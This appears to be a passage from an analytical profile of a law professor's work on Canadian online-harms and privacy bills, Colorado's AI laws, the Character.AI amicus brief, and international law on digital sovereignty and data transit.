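In July 2021, the heritage ministry published a plan to make platforms deal with five kinds of content: terrorist material, incitement to violence, hate speech, child sexual exploitation and intimate images shared without consent. The clinic wanted the government to abandon the plan altogether, and responded with *Overhauling the Online Harms Proposal in Canada* (Stevens and Krishnamurthy, 2021). Yuan Stevens, who was articling at the clinic, drafted most of the response.

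Under the plan, a platform would have had 24 hours to block unlawful content after somebody reported it. The maximum fine was 5 per cent of worldwide revenue or $25 million. Stevens and Krishnamurthy predicted that companies would delete large amounts of lawful speech to be safe, and that this would harm minorities most, because platforms and their software already mistakenly removed minorities' posts more often than other people's. Even Germany's much-criticised law reserved its 24-hour deadline for "manifestly" unlawful posts. Stevens and Krishnamurthy wanted Canada to require platforms to act "expeditiously" instead.

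They described a real incentive, which matches what Raso and colleagues had found about automated removal. But they did not estimate how many lawful posts would disappear. A woman whose former partner has posted intimate pictures of her also needs them taken down within hours, and a deadline as vague as "expeditiously" gives her little basis for insisting that the platform do so.

Stevens and Krishnamurthy objected even more strongly to a requirement that platforms look for harmful content themselves. A platform can find illegal posts only by scanning every post, so the government would have enlisted companies in mass surveillance. They also thought the requirement broke Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico, which forbids treating a platform as if it had created what its users post.

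The platforms would then have had to report some of what they found to the police. The government proposed two versions of this requirement. Under one, a company would tell the RCMP when it suspected an imminent risk of serious harm. Under the other, it would report certain suspected crimes, with terrorist content and incitement going to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), the domestic spy agency. Under both, the government could require the company to include users' names.

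If a filter had mistaken a student's angry poem about a war for incitement, the platform might have removed the poem. Under the second version, the platform might also have sent her name to an intelligence agency without any of its staff having read the poem. Stevens and Krishnamurthy wanted companies to be required to report only child exploitation material that they came across in their normal work, much as existing Canadian law required.

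This was the clinic's most persuasive review, partly because of how it used foreign law. The reviews of Bill C-27 treated other countries' laws as models for Canada to catch up with, whereas Stevens and Krishnamurthy used them mainly to show how far the plan went beyond what other democracies did. They also explained how each of the plan's powers would make the others more dangerous, an argument that doesn't depend on the law in Germany or Australia.

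Other respondents also wanted the ministry to reconsider the 24-hour deadline and the duty to search for harmful content, according to *What We Heard*, the Government of Canada's February 2022 summary of the consultation.

### The expert panel and Bill C-63

The following month, the heritage minister appointed an expert group to advise on a new design. Its members included Krishnamurthy (Government of Canada, 2022), whose critique of the 2021 plan was one of his fiercest and may have led to his invitation. The group, which held nine workshops, also included the head of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Emily Laidlaw, a law professor whose criticism of the 2021 plan Krishnamurthy and Stevens had cited.

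The government says the group's advice led to Bill C-63, the proposed Online Harms Act of February 2024. The bill met several of the clinic's objections. It kept a 24-hour removal deadline only for material that sexually victimises children and for intimate images shared without consent, and it did not generally require platforms to search for harmful content. Its broadest obligation, a "duty to act responsibly", would have required platforms to take adequate measures to reduce users' exposure to harmful content. The Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression, a group convened by a think tank, had recommended a duty of that name in 2021.

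The experts advised as a group, and participants in the public consultation had pushed for similar changes, so nobody can credit the changes to Krishnamurthy in particular. His membership in the group also doesn't show which parts of the bill he supported. He published a chapter on a "duty to act responsibly" in 2026.

In March 2026, the minister reconvened the group, with Krishnamurthy still a member, to advise on problems that had grown since 2022, including AI chatbots and companions (Government of Canada, 2026).

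### What became of the bills

Bills C-27 and C-63 lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Parliament had passed two other internet bills in 2023, the Online Streaming Act (Bill C-11) and the Online News Act (Bill C-18).

By then, the committee had accepted one of Krishnamurthy's requests. A witness reported in Policy Options that members from all parties had agreed to add "the best interests of the child" to Bill C-27. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2023) had asked for the same words, and its request probably carried more weight than Krishnamurthy's testimony.

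The government tried again with Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, on 15 June 2026. It would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for handling children's data, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026). Both measures are in the spirit of what Krishnamurthy told the committee. But Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) notes that the independent privacy commissioner, the clinic's example of a good regulator, would not enforce the law, which may not take effect until about 2030. Experts are divided over the government's plan for a new digital regulator covering both privacy and online safety, according to Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work*.

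Neither this bill nor the new online safety bill is a general AI law like AIDA. Bill C-36 includes rights against automated decisions, but it covers only the private sector, so it would not meet the clinic's demand for rules on the government's AI.

The government introduced the online safety bill, C-34, five days before the privacy bill and three months after the expert group reconvened. It covers large social media platforms and AI chatbots, and would bar children under 16 from social media unless a platform obtains approval for a safety plan. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026) points out that the bill does not require platforms to remove hate speech, which was one of the main demands of the 2021 plan. But it keeps the large fines, and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association has warned, as Stevens and Krishnamurthy did in 2021, that platforms could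 suppress lawful speech to avoid them. The minister said in December 2026 that he was open to amendments, which the committee is due to consider in the new year.

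## Work in Colorado since 2023: a state AI law, a chatbot lawsuit and sovereign AI

Unlike Canada, which never enacted AIDA, Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, the year after Krishnamurthy moved there. He sat on the state task force that tried to fix the law, but legislators replaced it before it took effect. His clinic filed a brief in a chatbot lawsuit over a teenager's death, and he wrote three articles on how far governments should control the internet and AI.

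### Colorado's AI Act

The 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, was meant to stop AI from discriminating against people in "consequential decisions", such as whether they get a loan or a job. A company would have had to tell people when it used AI in such a decision and let them correct wrong data and appeal to a human, according to CPR News' *Revise, delay or implement?* (2025). It would also have had to publish what kinds of AI it used and how it managed the known risks. Only the attorney general could enforce these duties.

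AIDA had left its central term to be defined in later regulations, whereas the Colorado law named the fields it covered, including education, banking, hiring and health care. It placed duties on developers, who build AI systems, and "deployers", who use them. If a hospital bought software to rank job applicants, both the hospital and the software company would have owed a duty of care to prevent discrimination. The hospital would also have had to assess the software's impact.

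Governor Jared Polis signed the law but asked legislators to change it to focus on developers rather than on the small companies that use their products. The legislature turned its old task force on facial recognition into the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), and Polis appointed Krishnamurthy to it.

### Where the task force got stuck

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force had 26 members, including business representatives, consumer advocates, academics and four legislators. It met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. Its *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorted the proposed changes by how much agreement they had attracted. Only a handful of minor changes appeared to have consensus, and the report did not list them.

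Members thought that with more time they could agree on a tighter definition of a consequential decision, on exemptions, and on what developers should tell deployers. Some other disputes depended on each other. If the law required impact assessments at fixed intervals, for example, nobody would need to settle which changes to a system were big enough to trigger a new one.

They disagreed most about the law's main provisions, including how large a part AI must play in a decision before the law applies and whether companies should owe a duty of care at all. They also disagreed about the right to appeal, trade secrets and the partial exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees. The task force made no substantive recommendation on these questions.

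The report is good evidence of what members disagreed about, but it does not record what each one believed. Krishnamurthy told CPR News in May 2025 that members had never agreed on whether Colorado needed such a law, because industry thought existing anti-discrimination laws were enough. He thought those laws were "very unlikely" to be effective without some transparency about how companies build and use these systems, and "rules of the road" for testing and monitoring them. He also said fear about the law's scope had derailed talks on making it less burdensome.

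The reporter went further, paraphrasing him as doubting that existing discrimination law applied to automated systems at all. That would be hard to defend, since American employment law already lets people challenge some practices for their unequal results without proving prejudice. Krishnamurthy's quoted point is stronger, because a rejected applicant can hardly bring such a claim if she never learns that software ranked her.

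Opponents also had practical objections. Chris Erickson, a venture capitalist, gave the example of a restaurant that receives a hundred applications for one job. It would have to explain the rejection to 99 people, all of whom could appeal even though the job had been filled. The exemption for small firms might have spared the restaurant some of this, but a large employer could expect many such appeals. Krishnamurthy's university joined other public colleges in warning that the law would stifle research.

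### A replacement before the law began

Two attempts to amend the law failed in 2025, according to Axios' *Colorado nears deal to amend AI law* (2026). The legislature instead postponed the law to June 2026 (Colorado Public Radio, *AI policy group makes recommendations*). Polis then formed another working group, which Krishnamurthy does not list among his appointments. In March 2026, the group proposed what Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Working Group Proposes Revamping Colorado AI Act* calls a near-total rewrite.

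Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the old law in April (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the law. Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Under the new law, a landlord who uses scoring software to choose tenants must tell applicants beforehand. If the landlord rejects an applicant, he has 30 days to explain the decision in plain language, including the software's part in it. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a "meaningful" human review (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*), but cannot sue under this law. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give the landlord 60 days to fix a violation. If the applicant sues under existing discrimination law, the court will divide the blame between landlord and developer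 according to fault. Holland & Knight (2026) points out that neither can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other.

The old law required companies to take steps to prevent discrimination, while the new one mainly requires notice, according to Scace (2026) in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The new law therefore keeps much of the transparency Krishnamurthy wanted but does less to require testing and monitoring. This is a real loss because a rejected tenant can challenge her own score but cannot see whether the software gives lower scores to people like her across thousands of applications, which a proper impact assessment might reveal.

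The attorney general's office published draft rules in August and October 2026. It told businesses it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a promise does not bind future enforcement, and asked for at least another year to comply. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations jointly asked for stronger rules.

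### The Character.AI lawsuit

Sewell Seltzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with AI-generated characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that they had knowingly marketed a predatory chatbot to children and that it had encouraged her son's suicidal thoughts, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group.

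The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected both the chatbot's output and its users' right to receive it. The amendment restricts the government's power to punish speech, but damages for speech in a private lawsuit can also violate it because a court orders the payment.

On 31 March 2025 the Colorado clinic filed an amicus brief supporting Garcia on behalf of three youth groups, Encode, Design It For Us and Young People's Alliance. Five students drafted the brief under Krishnamurthy's supervision. It presents the clients' case, so it is weaker evidence of his own opinions than his articles. In another case that year, against Snap and Meta, the clinic represented internet advocacy groups that supported neither side.

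Grigic, in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*, describes the brief's argument that text from a large language model, the kind of software behind the chatbot, is not speech. The model generates text by applying statistical methods to its training data, and the brief contended that no human intent or expressive purpose lies behind the result. It noted that copyright law also does not protect work without a human author. It also argued that the judge could not decide the question before the parties had produced any evidence.

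The copyright comparison is weak, because copyright determines who can own a text, while the First Amendment limits the government's power to suppress it. A state cannot ban Shakespeare's plays just because nobody owns them. If a chatbot's output were never speech, a state could presumably forbid chatbots to criticise the governor. The argument for waiting was better, because it did not require the judge to settle these questions.

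Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on 21 May 2025. She was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, but she did not adopt the brief's broader claim that such output can never be speech. FIRE, a free-speech group that quotes the phrase in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, called her analysis cursory.

Character Technologies and Google sought permission for an immediate appeal. FIRE supported the request, as did NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), which represent technology companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two digital rights groups, also supported it. They argued that a chatbot's output reflects human choices, including those developers make in training, according to Neowin's *The EFF's latest legal battle reveals a grim free speech fight*.

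That argument resembles one Krishnamurthy and Chander made in 2018, that platforms are not neutral because their algorithms embody their makers' choices. This does not make every such choice protected speech. Carmakers make design choices too, and drivers can still sue them over faulty brakes. But if developers trained a chatbot to talk in a particular way, it is harder to say that its output has no human purpose behind it.

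The companies agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled in the case on whether a chatbot's output is speech. The question still matters to legislators because companies will be able to challenge chatbot safety laws, such as the one Colorado passed in 2026, more easily if output is speech.

### Borrowing from the law of the sea

Krishnamurthy's recent articles are mostly about the powers of states. Governments and international lawyers generally agree that a state's sovereignty covers the cables, servers and users on its territory. In *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty* (2025), Krishnamurthy accepted this as the prevailing view of current law but argued for a different rule in future.

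He objected that sovereignty allows a state to disconnect its network from the rest of the world. Human rights law restricts a state's power to keep its own residents from foreign information, but it gives much less protection to foreigners who want to reach a server inside the country. A Canadian can read an Indian newspaper's website largely because India permits it.

He found a model in the law of the sea, which he knew from representing Bangladesh in its boundary disputes with Myanmar and India. A coastal state has sovereignty over the water within 12 nautical miles of its coast, but must let foreign ships pass if they do no harm. From there to 200 miles, in its "exclusive economic zone", it controls fishing and other resources but has much less power over passing ships. Two states can also have rights in the same place. In parts of the Bay of Bengal, Bangladesh controls the resources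 of the seabed while India or Myanmar controls those of the water above.

Krishnamurthy would similarly give a state full control over its most sensitive networks, such as those for defence or the power grid. Foreigners could reach other computers in the country as long as they did no harm. Traffic passing through the country between two points outside it would have stronger protection, like a ship in the economic zone.

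One objection is that the internet consists of machines on land. He replied that people also build ships from materials found on land and sail them from ports, yet the sea has its own law because people find that useful.

This shows that states could create a separate law for the internet, but gives them little reason to want one. The modern law of the sea gave coastal states rights to oil and fish by extending their powers over waters they had not controlled before. Under Krishnamurthy's plan, states would have to give up powers they already have.

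### A right of passage for data

In *The Internet and the Lost Law of Transit* (Yale Law Journal, 2026), Krishnamurthy proposed extending international law's protection of transit to the internet. For centuries, this law has required states to allow some journeys that cross their territory but begin and end elsewhere. He drew six principles from a survey of the transit rules and found similar ideas in domestic laws on networks and utilities. He attributed the internet's exclusion from the transit rules to a historical accident.

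The article proposes applying the rules for international straits such as Hormuz to core internet infrastructure, according to the University of Colorado Law School. A strait is a better comparison than the economic zone because it can lie entirely within the territorial waters of the states beside it, just as a cable can lie within a state's land borders, and those states must still let ships through.

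Suppose a hospital in Kenya sends a scan to a specialist in France over a cable that crosses Egypt. If Egypt had to treat the cable like a strait, it would have to let the scan through and could not charge a toll merely because the shortest route crossed its territory. It could still regulate websites and users at home.

The comparison fails in several ways. The strait is natural, but a company had to pay for the cable, so the law would need to distinguish a fair price from a toll. Data can often take another route, whereas a tanker has no other way out of the Persian Gulf. Egypt could also let the scan pass and keep a copy, so a right of passage would not protect the patient's privacy.

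Dangerous traffic poses a harder problem. *Innocent Packets?* applied the same comparison to military cyber operations routed through other countries, and observed that most states have limited ability to intercept and monitor traffic crossing their networks. Egypt might be unable to tell the scan from an attack on a French hospital, so a rule that protected the scan could also protect the attack.

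Krishnamurthy's favourite precedent is Denmark, which charged ships a toll to enter the Baltic from the early 15th century until 1857. In *The method in Iran's madness?* (Miami Herald, 2026), he described how the United States refused to pay, after which the main trading nations bought out the tolls with a single payment. The story is encouraging, but Denmark gave way only when a rising power objected and other countries compensated it.

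Hormuz is a less encouraging example. Iran began blocking the strait in February 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked it, and soon demanded tolls of up to $2 million per ship. Krishnamurthy thought both the tolls and the attack were illegal. He also acknowledged that guarantees of free transit have repeatedly come under pressure as the international order behind them weakened. By his own account that is happening now, so this is a difficult time to ask states for a new guarantee.

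### Sovereign AI

The transit article is about states that block other people's traffic, while governments that want "sovereign AI" are more worried that somebody will cut them off. In *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*, consensusdrift reports that roughly 50 government-backed projects of this kind existed outside the United States and China in 2024, in about 30 countries. By January 2026 there were nearly 130 in more than 50 countries, according to Kurosaki (2026) in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*.

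Krishnamurthy's next article, "The Sovereign AI Myth", is due in the Michigan Journal of International Law. In 2025 he presented work on the same subject, titled "The Trouble with AI Sovereignty". Both titles indicate that he is sceptical of sovereign AI.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), also sceptical, considers complete self-sufficiency impossible for most countries because AI depends on enormous investment and highly specialised suppliers. Even a country with its own data centres may rely on the American cloud companies that Krishnamurthy studied in 2022. American companies operated 18 per cent of the 775 data centre projects examined in a study of projects outside the United States, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the investment, according to Tech Policy Press' *Rethinking Sovereign AI as Strategy*.

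But governments have good reasons to want some independence. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main reaction abroad was fear of an American "kill switch", according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. Many governments also want less than self-sufficiency. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* describes Chile and Taiwan investing in open-source models for cultural reasons, and France and Brazil building their capacity to regulate. A country that cannot make its own chips might still keep a modest model running in its hospitals if a foreign supplier withdrew. It is therefore fair to call the most ambitious plans for sovereign AI a myth, but not these more limited ones.

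Kurosaki raises a problem for Krishnamurthy's earlier articles too. A spy who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, leaves the original working normally. Most Western states recognise a violation of sovereignty only when an intrusion does damage, disables something or interferes with government functions, so the theft might not count as a violation. The African Union holds that any unauthorised access by a state is unlawful, and Kurosaki thinks international law is moving towards that position.

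In 2025 Krishnamurthy called the African Union's view troubling because it condemned access that did no harm. His own scheme offers a possible compromise, in which a state could include its AI training computers among the sensitive networks it fully controls and let ordinary traffic pass freely. That would work only if governments kept the list of sensitive networks short, but many now treat AI as a strategic asset and would be tempted to add every large data centre.
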